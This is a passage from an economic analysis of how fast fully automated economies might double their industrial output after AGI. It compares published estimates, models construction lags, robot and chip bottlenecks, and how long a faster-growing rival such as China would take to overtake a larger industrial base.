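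In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026), an economist who has worked at OpenAI, starts from labour instead of factories. Cunningham supposes there are 100 million AI workers and that their number doubles every year, roughly in line with the growth in AI chips. In a textbook model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce while capital stays fixed raises output by 59%. As investment lets capital catch up with the workforce, output also comes to double about every year. This result assumes that robots multiply as fast as chips, an assumption that Binder's tables are meant to test.

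The agreement on a doubling time of about a year is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on the series. This small group works from the same American data, so a mistake about how factories reproduce could affect all their estimates.

### Doubts about the calculation itself

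Some readers of Binder's series suspect that advanced chips would limit growth. One argued that manufacturers would struggle to double cutting-edge production every year with current technology, and that the difficulty might appear only around the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could expand their production early. He acknowledged that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his data. An input-output table shows an industry's average costs, not whether one essential machine comes from a handful of suppliers who can't quickly train more workers or build more machines.

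The tables also treat America as a closed economy that makes everything it uses by American methods, but it imports many of its chips and machine tools. Binder ran a coarser version for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, the maximum growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. The coarser data lower all the rates somewhat, and differences between countries may partly reflect how statisticians value old buildings.

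The analysis doesn't cover China, the country that matters most for this question. Binder told a reader that he couldn't find reliable Chinese data but would expect a somewhat higher growth rate, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital. If he's right, China would start with more industrial stock and with methods that reproduce it faster, although the United States could copy those methods.

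Grilo (2026), in the online forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the broader criticism that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculation gives the speed that physical production allows and can't predict whether anyone will automate every mine or give up that much consumption.

### Why most economists expect far less

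Sam Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is one of the fuller critiques of fast-growth models. It predates Binder's work and responds to earlier papers that used a simpler model, in which output is A × K^α once machines have replaced labour. K is capital, A is the level of technology, and α measures how much output rises when capital does. If α is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above, output reaches infinity in a finite time. Hammond calls this a knife edge and doubts that a forecast should rest on it.

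He is right over a very long period, but a race between two countries may last only a few doublings. If α is 0.9, the growth rate falls by 29% after five doublings and by half after ten. If α is 0.7, the growth rate falls by about two-thirds after five, which would matter a lot. There is no obvious reason for α to be that low while there is still room to build, since a second factory with its own robots and power supply should produce as much as the first.

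Hammond also argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, but this doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which doesn't rely on any. His objection about demand is stronger. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he expects that production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving unused industrial capacity comparable to China's empty cities. A government that wants power stations and missiles can keep ordering them regardless of profit, but private investors might stop well before the physical limit. Hammond can't imagine sustained GDP growth of 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. However, GDP could grow much more slowly than the output of machines.

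Most economists' forecasts are much lower still. Binder replies that they leave out full automation, which is true of several of the best-known ones. Cunningham (2025) points out that Acemoglu's estimate of 0.06% a year and Aghion and Bunel's 1% a year both effectively assume AI gets no better than it was when they wrote.

The growth economists Jones and Tonetti allow for better AI but argue that "weak links" limit its effect. When production needs many different tasks, improving the machines that do some of them helps little if people still do the rest slowly. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines for already automated tasks had kept improving. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), their model has output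 only 4% higher by 2040. Coey objects that the model includes no digital workers who could multiply, and that it spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, when companies would have strong reason to concentrate on the bottlenecks. Cunningham points out that an economy with a human bottleneck isn't fully automated. Weak links are a good reason to expect a long wait for an industrial explosion, but they are little help in estimating the doubling time afterwards.

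Two forecasts are harder to explain with this reply. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and they still predicted economic growth of only around 4% a year. Cunningham finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario. But AI could still be worse than people at some tasks in that scenario, and a robot that can find its way around any home may be no use in a foundry. RAND, the American research organisation, modelled a world with AI agents that resemble AGI and can replicate themselves, and found that embracing them could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If those agents are only software, the supply of human labour would still limit factories. If they include robots that can do any job, RAND and Binder really do disagree about how production works.

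Slow adoption is another common reason for caution. Cunningham responds with a case in which the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year. If possible output doubled annually, it would be 32 times today's after five years, and closing 3.5% of such a large gap would more than double actual output. This argument works for software, where the better technology exists whether or not anyone uses it, but less well for factories. An economy that adopts robots slowly also builds fewer factories, so its possible output doesn't grow 32-fold.

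### The estimates side by side

For a country that has fully automated production and reinvests heavily, a doubling time of one to two years has the most support. Shorter times require redesigned factories and very fast construction. Times much above two and a half years suggest that people consume most of the output, that permits or material shortages delay construction, or that some essential work still needs human labour.

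The table converts each estimate into the value of a threefold head start. For RAND, it adds the 3.8 points to ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Value of a threefold head start | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, redesigned production | 4–8 months | 6–13 months | Existing or older technology chosen for cheap labour; no consumption |
| Shulman | Months | Less than 19 months | AI and robots do essentially all work |
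| Binder, present methods | 9–14 months | 14–22 months | Plants run day and night; no consumption |
| Davidson and Hadshar (Forethought) | About a year, perhaps a few | 19 months or more | Today's physical technology; abundant AI management |
| Cunningham | About a year | 19 months | AI workers, including robots, double every year |
| Binder's all-electric economy, with lags added | 19–21 months | 30–33 months | Nuclear, or solar with four hours of storage; no consumption |
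| Binder, with consumption | 15–26 months | 23–41 months | A little over half of net output reinvested |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy case | 2.5 years | 3.9 years | Factories copy themselves in two years; three-quarters reinvested |
| Growth that Hammond doubts could last | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | GDP rises by 30% a year |
| RAND, AI agents | About 12 years | About 20 years | AGI-like agents in a standard growth model |
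| Experts' "rapid progress" forecast | About 18 years | About 28 years | AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all |

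## Does a larger existing base speed up the first doublings?

A larger base speeds up the first doublings only if a greater share of it is industrial capital. An economy three times the size of another, but otherwise identical, has three times the capacity to build but also three times as much to double, so both take equally long. An economy with more machine tools, steelworks and power stations doubles sooner than one of the same size with more shops and houses. This mix matters because the first doubling is the slowest. In the most detailed model available, America takes two and a half to four and a half years after full automation to double its energy output, and one to two years for each further doubling.

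### Why today's economies start slowly

A fully automated America would begin with the industries it has now, most of which serve consumers. Restaurants and hospitals can't build excavators. The table compares some industries' present shares of output with their shares in the mix of industries that would grow fastest, as calculated in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth | Increase in share |
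|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16-fold |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11-fold |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4-fold |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8-fold |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1-fold |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4-fold |

The shares are only rough because prices would change so much, but the last column shows what is scarce. Machinery output has to go through four more doublings than the whole economy before everything can grow at the maximum rate.

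Binder models this change with a coarser version of the American tables, which has 71 industries instead of 398. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. If x is output, z is capacity and z′ is the speed at which capacity grows, the planner faces two limits:

x ≤ z

Ax + Dz + Bz′ + c ≤ x

The first means that no industry can produce more than its capacity. The second is the balance equation from the previous section, except that it adds consumption, c, and makes wear and new building depend on capacity instead of output. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level, so people get neither richer nor poorer.

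The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, in the mix of goods that grows fastest. Most other long-term goals would lead to nearly the same path. Even a planner who wanted only shoes would do best to build up machinery and metals first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem.

At first, consumption takes most of the economy's output, leaving little for new capital. If consumption stays fixed as output grows, the share available for reinvestment rises. With plants running around the clock, reinvestment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. No real country would freeze living standards for that long, but even a generous allowance for consumption growth after the first year lengthens the first doubling of energy output only from 2.4 years to 3.2.

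Machinery and primary metals double within months in this model because America makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the industries that growth depends on. They already make up a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect, and they need a lot of capital to expand. Everything else needs energy, so Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years utility output takes to reach each multiple of today's level.

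| Assumptions | Years to 2× | Years to 4× | Years to 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present plant hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At present operating hours, the first three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. Running around the clock shortens them to 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. By the third doubling, the economy is close to the fastest-growing mix, so the steady growth rate from the previous section approximates later growth well. Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months.

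### Construction lags and order queues

Those times are for a power station that starts work as soon as its materials arrive. Construction lags slow both the change in the economy's mix and the growth that follows. Each cell in the table gives the years to reach 2× and then 4× today's utilities output for a combination of lags and reinvestment share. The share includes replacing worn-out capital, and all plants run around the clock.

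| Average construction lag | Reinvestment as high as useful | Half of output reinvested | 30% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4, then 3.8 | 2.6, then 4.5 | 3.8, then 6.6 |
| Half a year | 4.1, then 6.0 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 |
| One year | 5.6, then 7.8 | 5.8, then 8.4 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Half a year of lag delays the first doubling by about 20 months in the first column, far more than cutting reinvestment to half of output does. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help in the early years, because machine makers and builders can't expand any faster. A government that ordered people to consume less would therefore gain little at first but more later. Binder expects average lags of roughly four to six months, so electricity would double in about four years and again in another two.

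Lags at the start could be longer than those in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which are based on build times and leave out order backlogs. Leaving out backlogs makes sense for steady growth, since the makers of turbines and transformers would expand along with everyone else. But if manufacturers have already promised several years of output to other customers, a country that wants 50 turbines in the first year has to wait or outbid those customers. A country that makes its own turbines can put its own orders first.

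The model also begins with a mature automated economy. In practice, investors might take time to move their money, and builders would still be learning to use robots. But companies will probably have built many data centres, power stations and robot factories before full automation arrives, so the economy may start with a better mix than America's 2017 tables show. Binder doesn't try to estimate which effect is larger.

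### What a slow start does for a threefold lead

The slow first doubling gives a larger country more time before a smaller rival reaches its present size. Suppose America automates first, while a country with three times its energy output doesn't grow. To catch up, America has to double its output and then grow another 50%, which takes log2(1.5), or 0.585, of the second doubling time. If plants run around the clock, this takes 2.4 + 1.4 × 0.585, or about 3.2 years. At present plant hours, it takes about 5.4 years. If output doubled every year from the start, it would take 19 months.

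China's actual lead in electricity is about 2.3-fold, and America would need 2.7 to 4.7 years of compounding growth to make it up. With half of output reinvested, a half-year construction lag would lengthen the time needed to make up a threefold lead to about 5.6 years.

But these figures exaggerate how long the larger country can wait to start, because it also has to go through a slow first doubling. By the time America has tripled its energy output, it has also rebuilt its industry around machinery and metals. If the larger country starts only then, the two have equal energy output, but America is growing much faster. The larger country takes 2.4 years to double its output, and by then America has more than quadrupled its own and leads by 13 units to 6. America eventually settles at about three times the other country's size.

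The next table shows what happens if the larger country starts 19 months after the smaller one. Both follow the round-the-clock path from the American model, without construction lags.

| Years since the smaller country started | Smaller country's energy output | Larger country's energy output | Larger country's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 5.4 | 11 | 12 | 1.1 |
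| 6.5 | 25 | 24 | 1.0 |

The slow start cancels out in the long run because it delays both countries equally. The break-even delay is about 19 months, the same as without a transition. (At present plant hours, it is about 25 months because steady growth is slower.) But the smaller country takes six and a half years to catch up, instead of 19 months. If a war or blockade came in the third year, the larger base would still be a major advantage, even though its owner had started too late to keep the lead.

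### Seeding a new automated sector

A simpler model shows why a bigger initial push saves so little time. Imagine that investors build a new sector in which robots staff every factory. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g, while the old economy, which produces Y a year and stays the same size, also sends it a share s of its output. The new sector's capital, K, then grows according to:

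K′ = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is:

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY, so:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

The doubling time does not depend on output Y, so a country with ten times the output of another doubles in the same time if both divert the same share s. That share has only a weak effect because it appears inside a logarithm. Tripling s cuts the term gκ/s to a third, which saves at most ln(3)/g, or about 1.1/g years.

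The table works this through for g = 0.6 and κ = 3.

| Share of output diverted | Years to double | Years to double with three times the share | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 10.7 | 1.8 |

Binder gets similar results from the same kind of model, about five years for a share of 13% and about twelve years for 0.1%. The 13% is a rough ceiling for America today. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, but only 13 percentage points of that go into structures, equipment and housing. Most of the rest of the economy makes things a robot factory couldn't use.

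When two countries compete, the quantity to compare is sY, the amount of useful capital goods each sends to its new sector every year. If both start at the same time, a country with three times the sY has three times as much automated capital at any date. The other country reaches any given level at most 1.1/g years later, which is 22 months in this example. The lag is shorter in the early months, when the new sector consists mostly of goods sent by the old economy. A country with a third of its rival's sY then takes six months to build what its rival built in two.

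A small country can make up for its size by diverting a larger share of its output to automated production. If it diverts 12%, it starts with the same industrial stock as a country with three times the output that diverts 4%. This works only if the extra share consists of steel, machines and building work.

### Which parts of the existing base help

America has about $50 trillion of fixed assets. In Binder's model, letting the planner tear some of them down for parts brings the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most, even if builders recover an unrealistically large part of the value. People are still using most of these assets, and the largest surplus is in housing, which is little use for making turbines. Persuading people to put off buying cars and refrigerators hardly helps either, because durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

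The mix of the starting stock may matter more than a threefold lead in its total size. An economy that already had the fastest-growing mix would double every 12 months if it ran around the clock and every 16 months at present hours. It would reach eight times its starting energy output in 2.9 years around the clock or 3.9 years at present hours, compared with 4.9 or 7.7 years for an economy that started with America's mix. To gain the same two to nearly four years from size alone, a country would have to start about four to seven times as large. These are upper limits on the advantage, because an economy with exactly the fastest-growing mix would make nothing for its own people.

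Power stations are probably the most valuable part of an existing base. Part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion* ranks industries by payback time, which is how long an industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers use up in the process. The payback time is about a month for machine tools and for the kinds of power station in use now, but about 19 months for a power industry built from today's solar panels. For a country that plans to expand without burning more coal and gas, power would therefore be the slowest thing to build, and existing power capacity would help the most.

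China's industrial mix looks better suited to fast growth than America's. China makes about five times as much steel per unit of electricity as America does, and primary metals are one of the industries that America would have to expand most. China is relatively weak in power generation, but it is adding capacity. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, it has recently begun building more nuclear plants than the rest of the world combined. Nobody has yet run the transition model on Chinese data, so any estimate of how many months this mix would save is a guess.

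An existing base might also produce far more before robots take over the work. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note describes an earlier phase in which AI directs human workers. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold in this phase, because workers would become about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times better and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. Countries with many factories would gain more output in absolute terms, but if every country's output rose tenfold, the ratios between them would stay the same.

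A tenfold increase in output from existing plants seems too high to me. According to American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average one from the same inputs, and AI could plausibly fix the causes of only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. These figures imply that better management would fall far short of tripling output. More shifts could still raise output substantially, and Binder also expects factories to hire people during the early boom, when machines are scarce and goods are expensive. A country with idle plants and experienced workers would benefit first.

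### Robot factories and reducers

In the transition model, robots are easy to make compared with energy and raw materials. About 20 million are at work by the fourth year in the round-the-clock case, and hundreds of millions by the eighth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine whether manufacturers could supply that many. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and that money is no constraint. They leave out robots that build other robots, so their estimates apply to the period before production starts to compound.

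Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the first obstacle to making more is the lack of factories. Building a new one takes six to nine months in China if everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. That gives China a lead of 15 to 18 months on the first wave of production. If output doubles every year, this lead is worth almost as much as starting with a base three times as large. But Western companies could convert car plants, which takes six to ten months. Ford converted a plant of three million square feet in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Old car factories are therefore a useful part of America's industrial stock, even if demand for cars has fallen.

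The number of factories needed is large but not absurd. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The plants would need about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

Parts are harder to supply. Each robot joint needs a reducer, a set of precision gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the type that carries heavy loads in places such as the thighs. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers, the type common in elbows, which is enough for the same number of robots at four each. Both figures assume that robot makers buy the entire supply. If one robot does the work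 of four full-time people, as the transition model assumes, 500,000 robots replace two million workers.

Cameras, bearings and batteries are far less scarce than reducers. Reducer makers can expand because, although their gears must be accurate to within micrometres, they don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand is strong enough, which would supply 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which would reduce the number of robots that could be built.

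Binder regards these supply estimates as broadly comparable with the transition model's robot numbers. I'm less reassured, because the model's 20 million robots are for America alone, while the supply estimates are global. Many of the fastest-growing suppliers are Chinese and are in the same manufacturing clusters as the companies that assemble the robots. America could have plenty of steel, power and factory space for its robots and still depend on a rival for their joints.

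A small starting base can delay large-scale production by years, even when output grows quickly. During the Second World War, American output of synthetic rubber grew about 4.6-fold a year, slightly faster than output of tanks, which grew about 4.5-fold. But the rubber industry began from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency. Simple products are an exception. Ukrainian workshops with no conventional factories behind them helped raise production of small attack drones to more than two million a year.

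### Are advanced chips the slowest link?

Factories without workers need computers to run them, and few countries have any part in the supply chain for the most advanced chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI did all of the engineering and quickly trained more technicians, there would still be a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, can produce about 65 a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. The post assumes there are no humanoid robots, though, so some of the obstacles it describes would shrink in a fully automated economy.

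Binder told readers who feared a chip bottleneck that chips would be a small cost in an economy with the right mix of capital. A plant that replaces 1,000 workers needs eight servers, which cost $3.4 million at the prices in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. But an economy that starts with the wrong mix would have to expand chip production very quickly, and one of those readers questioned whether extra money could make such a complicated industry grow that fast.

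How much computing a worker's job requires is the most important unknown here. If the job takes ten times as much as Binder assumes, the same plant needs about $33 million of servers, which is still affordable. If it takes a thousand times as much, the servers cost over $3 billion, and chips would hold back the whole economy. Binder accepts that this would slow growth seriously but expects the slowdown to be brief, because AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

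Another reader suggested using older kinds of chips, which manufacturers can make without EUV machines. These chips use more electricity for the same work, so they suit a country with a lot of power and few advanced chips, which may describe China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that American export controls have constrained China's AI development, and that China has concentrated on cheap models that are almost as good as the best. It also describes a Chinese "chokehold" on magnets and batteries, which robots need.

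A country can therefore be far ahead in total industrial stock but behind in the input that limits growth. Suppose China has the steel, builders and machinery to open 30 automated factories a year and America has enough for ten. If China can get chips for only five, its automated sector grows half as fast as America's at first, despite a threefold lead in everything else. China can still staff the other 25 factories with people, so the steel isn't wasted. Doubling its chip supply every year would remove the shortage in about 2.6 years. China could also stop selling magnets to America. If that left America with enough for only three factories a year, China would lead with five.

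Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that if rapid progress depends mainly on chip technology, the United States will lead, together with chip-making partners such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress depends on expanding the whole of industry, it predicts a bigger role for China and the Gulf states, which combine strong industrial bases with looser regulation. Chips are more likely to limit growth in the first year or two than later, because a country short of chips has a strong reason to use its first automated factories to make more.

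## How long does a faster-growing rival take to overtake?

A country whose industrial stock grows at 0.8 a year takes 2.7 years to overtake one that starts with three times the stock and half the growth rate. Overtaking takes much longer when the growth advantage is narrower. A country that doubles its stock every year must grow it 243-fold, over nearly eight years, to overtake a leader that starts with three times as much and doubles every 15 months.

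### The overtaking formula

Suppose the larger country starts with R units of stock and grows at rate g₁, while the smaller starts with one unit and grows at a faster rate, g₂. After t years they have R × e^(g₁t) and e^(g₂t). The two are equal when e^((g₂ − g₁)t) = R, so the overtaking time is:

t = ln(R) ÷ (g₂ − g₁)

For a threefold lead, ln(R) is 1.10. If the smaller country grows at a rate of 0.8 and the larger at 0.4, the smaller catches up in 1.10 ÷ 0.4, or 2.7 years. Over that period, the larger country grows from three units to nine and the smaller from one unit to nine.

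Suppose a rival starts with 1 unit of industrial stock and doubles it every year, while the leader starts with 3 units and doubles them every 1.25 years. Their continuous growth rates are 0.693 and 0.555 per year. Because these rates differ by only 0.139, the rival takes 7.9 years to catch up, and by then each country has 243 units.

For most of those years the smaller country seems to be losing. Its shortfall grows from two units at the start to about 20 after six years and four months, because the leader is adding to a much bigger stock. The shortfall then disappears in 19 months. Anyone tracking the difference in missiles or power stations, instead of the ratio, would get very little warning.

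### Why the number of doublings stays the same

If both countries in the second example grew twice as fast, the smaller one would overtake in four years instead of eight. But it would still have to double about eight times first. The number of doublings it needs is:

log2(R) × r ÷ (r − 1)

Here r is the smaller country's growth rate divided by the larger's. If both growth rates rise by the same factor, r doesn't change, so the smaller country overtakes sooner, but each country still builds the same amount before that happens. The table shows this for a larger country that starts with three times the industrial stock.

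| Smaller country's growth advantage | Doublings it needs | Growth in its stock | Years if it doubles every 6 months | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 17.4 | 177,000-fold | 8.7 | 17 | 87 |
| 25% faster | 7.9 | 243-fold | 4.0 | 7.9 | 40 |
| 50% faster | 4.8 | 27-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Twice as fast | 3.2 | 9-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |
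| Three times as fast | 2.4 | 5.2-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Larger country doesn't grow | 1.6 | 3-fold | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.9 |

A 10% advantage in growth rate is close to useless against a threefold lead, because the rival would have to expand its industry 177,000-fold to catch up, and no country is likely to do that under anything like constant conditions. Even a 25% advantage would not be enough if growth stopped after five doublings.

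An invention that adds the same amount to both growth rates, rather than multiplying them, does not change the time to overtake. If rates of 0.8 and 0.4 rise to 1.2 and 0.8, the gap is still 0.4 and overtaking still takes 2.7 years, but the smaller country has to double its industrial stock 4.8 times instead of 3.2.

The formula is also very sensitive to errors, because it divides by the difference between two uncertain growth rates. If the gap appears to be 0.1 a year but each rate could be off by 0.05, the true gap could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The smaller country might then overtake in as little as five and a half years, or never.

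### What could make the rates differ?

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates under many conditions, which can show how much each would matter in a race. In each row of the table, the two countries differ only in the condition named, and the slower-growing one starts with three times the other's industrial stock. The rows come from different stages of the calculation, so rates are comparable only within a row.

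| Faster country | Slower country | Growth rates | Years to overtake | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | Reinvests half | 0.80 and 0.40 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Runs plants non-stop | Round the clock, with normal stops | 0.95 and 0.59 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Round the clock, with normal stops | Present plant hours | 0.59 and 0.45 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Builds plants in six months | Builds plants in two years | 0.70 and 0.59 | 10 | 10 |
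| Burns fossil fuels | Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.79 and 0.45 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Burns fossil fuels | Nuclear | 0.79 and 0.50 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

If the country with the larger stock has the same growth advantage instead, its threefold lead becomes ninefold in the time the rival would have taken to catch up.

**Reinvestment.** The first row uses Binder's pair of rates. He considers two countries of equal size, where one saves everything and the other saves half, and finds that the first has twice the production of the second after two years (more exactly, 2.2 times). A country that saves 80% would take 4.6 years to overcome a threefold lead held by one that saves 50%.

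Saving more doesn't have this effect today. With the textbook formula K^0.25 × L^0.75, a country that doubles its reinvestment share eventually becomes about 26% richer but then grows no faster than before, because it lacks workers for the extra machines. Trammell argues similarly in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulation by the rich makes incomes diverge only if capital can readily replace labour. Under full automation, saving more would permanently raise the growth rate.

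The slow start described earlier delays the benefit of reinvesting more. In the transition model, where plants run round the clock and construction has no lag, a country that reinvests as much as is useful reaches eight times its starting energy output after 4.9 years. A country that starts three times as large but reinvests only 30% has grown about 2.6-fold by then, so the two are level.

**Plant hours.** Longer hours give a smaller advantage than they seem to, because much of the gain comes from keeping machines busy during existing shifts. Busier shifts alone raise growth from 0.45 to 0.55, and round-the-clock staffing adds only another 0.04. Non-stop operation adds far more, but machines might wear out faster. If all wear were proportional to use, the non-stop country would take about 3.7 years to overtake instead of 3.1. The other country could also easily copy the longer hours. Robots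 don't need extra pay for night shifts, so it would leave its plants idle only for some other reason, such as noise rules or a shortage of orders.

The table leaves out permit delays, which companies can partly plan around by applying before they buy anything. If every approval takes three years, companies in an economy that doubles every year have to apply for eight times the capacity they need now, which is awkward but possible. A fixed limit on yearly plant approvals does more damage, because construction then stops compounding. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast interview, Binder found roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That seems believable for rules that add cost or delay, but not for rules that cap the number of new plants.

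A complete ban would matter more than anything in the table. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the build-out would move to a neighboring state, and that if the whole country banned them while China went ahead, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If China began with three times the industrial stock of the United States and doubled it every year, while the United States kept doubling every 30 years, China would have about 85 times as much after five years.

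The advantage of fossil fuels over solar would probably shrink during the race. Solar with four hours of batteries supports a growth rate of 0.37 at 2023 costs and 0.49 at projected 2035 costs. That increase lengthens the time a fossil-fuelled economy needs to overtake a solar one from 2.6 years to 3.7. Fossil fuels would also become more expensive as the best deposits ran down. If oil and gas cost five times as much to extract, the fossil economy would grow at only 0.58 and need more than eight years to overtake the solar economy at 2030 costs.

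Coal lasts longest, and it is easier to mine in the United States than in China. Surface mines in the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, produce 29 tonnes per hour of miner's work. Chinese mines are on average 600 metres deep and get about 15 metres deeper every year. Any Chinese advantage in coal would have to come from a greater willingness to burn it.

### How similar are industrial economies?

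Binder concludes that industrial economies have similar maximum growth rates. In his comparison of rich countries, ten of the 16 with usable data have rates between 0.44 and 0.59, and the average is 0.54, the same as the American rate.

These growth rates are similar enough for estimating how fast an automated economy could double, but a race depends on small gaps between them. At 0.54, the United States would take 27 years to overtake a leader three times its size growing at Japan's 0.50, so that difference hardly matters. But France, at 0.68, could overcome a threefold lead held by a rival growing at Germany's 0.39 in less than four years if the whole gap is real.

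Binder guesses that China has a somewhat higher maximum growth rate than the United States, which could matter in a long race. If, for illustration, China grew at 0.65 and the United States at 0.59, a threefold Chinese lead would become fourfold in five years and 5.5-fold in ten. He also thinks developing countries might have higher rates, because their industries may rely more on labour, but he couldn't find detailed enough tables to check.

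An advantage in methods shouldn't last as long as an advantage in saving, because rivals can copy methods, but copying won't raise a country's reinvestment share if its voters want to consume. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson finds one objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest fairly convincing, which is that laggards copy techniques the leader worked hard to develop (technological diffusion). Growth also makes old methods easier to abandon. After five doublings, about 97% of a country's stock is new, and its owners could have built that part to any design they knew about.

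### Would an authoritarian state grow faster?

An authoritarian government may find it easier to hold down consumption and push through construction. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such regimes have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could become industrially dominant even after losing the race to AGI.

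MacAskill and Moorhouse's two reasons, higher reinvestment and weaker environmental rules, match the biggest gaps in the table above. If an authoritarian state burns fossil fuels and reinvests 80% of its net output, while a democracy uses nuclear power and reinvests half, their growth rates are about 0.63 and 0.25 per year. The authoritarian state would then close a threefold gap in 2.9 years. If it started with a threefold lead instead, its lead would grow to ninefold in the same time.

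The historical record gives little support to the idea that authoritarian states generally grow faster. *Playing the long game*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, reviews studies of democracy and growth. Several older studies found that democracy could harm growth, but more recent ones, which mostly use better methods and more data, find either no clear relationship or that democracy helps. Autocracies also tend to exaggerate their growth figures.

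The economist Max Roser argues that people who compare a fast-growing autocracy with a slow-growing democracy are usually comparing a poor country with a rich one. Poor countries can grow quickly by catching up, whoever governs them. This weakens the case that China's past growth advantage would carry over into a race between automated economies, where both countries would use the same new kind of worker. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses why catch-up growth could end altogether.

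Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with some autocracies growing very fast and others stagnating. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, calls this "autocratic gamble" one of the most firmly established facts in the field. According to Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Authoritarian Growth*, several autocracies have floundered for every one that grew rapidly. The gamble may be worth taking for a country that is behind, since average growth would leave it behind anyway, but a country with a threefold lead has less reason to take it.

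A listener to the Forethought conversation raised a different problem. AI might work out what a chair costs to make, but it can't easily determine what someone would pay for it, or what wage a person would want for digging a trench. Market prices reveal this information, so a planned economy might waste a lot even with excellent AI. The objection is strong for consumer goods but weaker for a state that mainly wants more steelworks and power stations, because the best mix of industries for fast growth hardly depends on what people eventually want to consume.

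All the historical evidence comes from economies that needed human workers, and many of democracy's usual advantages, such as better education, depend on those workers. An automated build-out would depend more on investment and construction, which some autocracies have been good at. Democracies have also done both well in wartime, so a democracy under threat might close much of the gap. Autocracies therefore look most likely to have an advantage in the first few years, before rival democracies feel threatened enough to respond as they have in wartime.

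### How China overtook the United States

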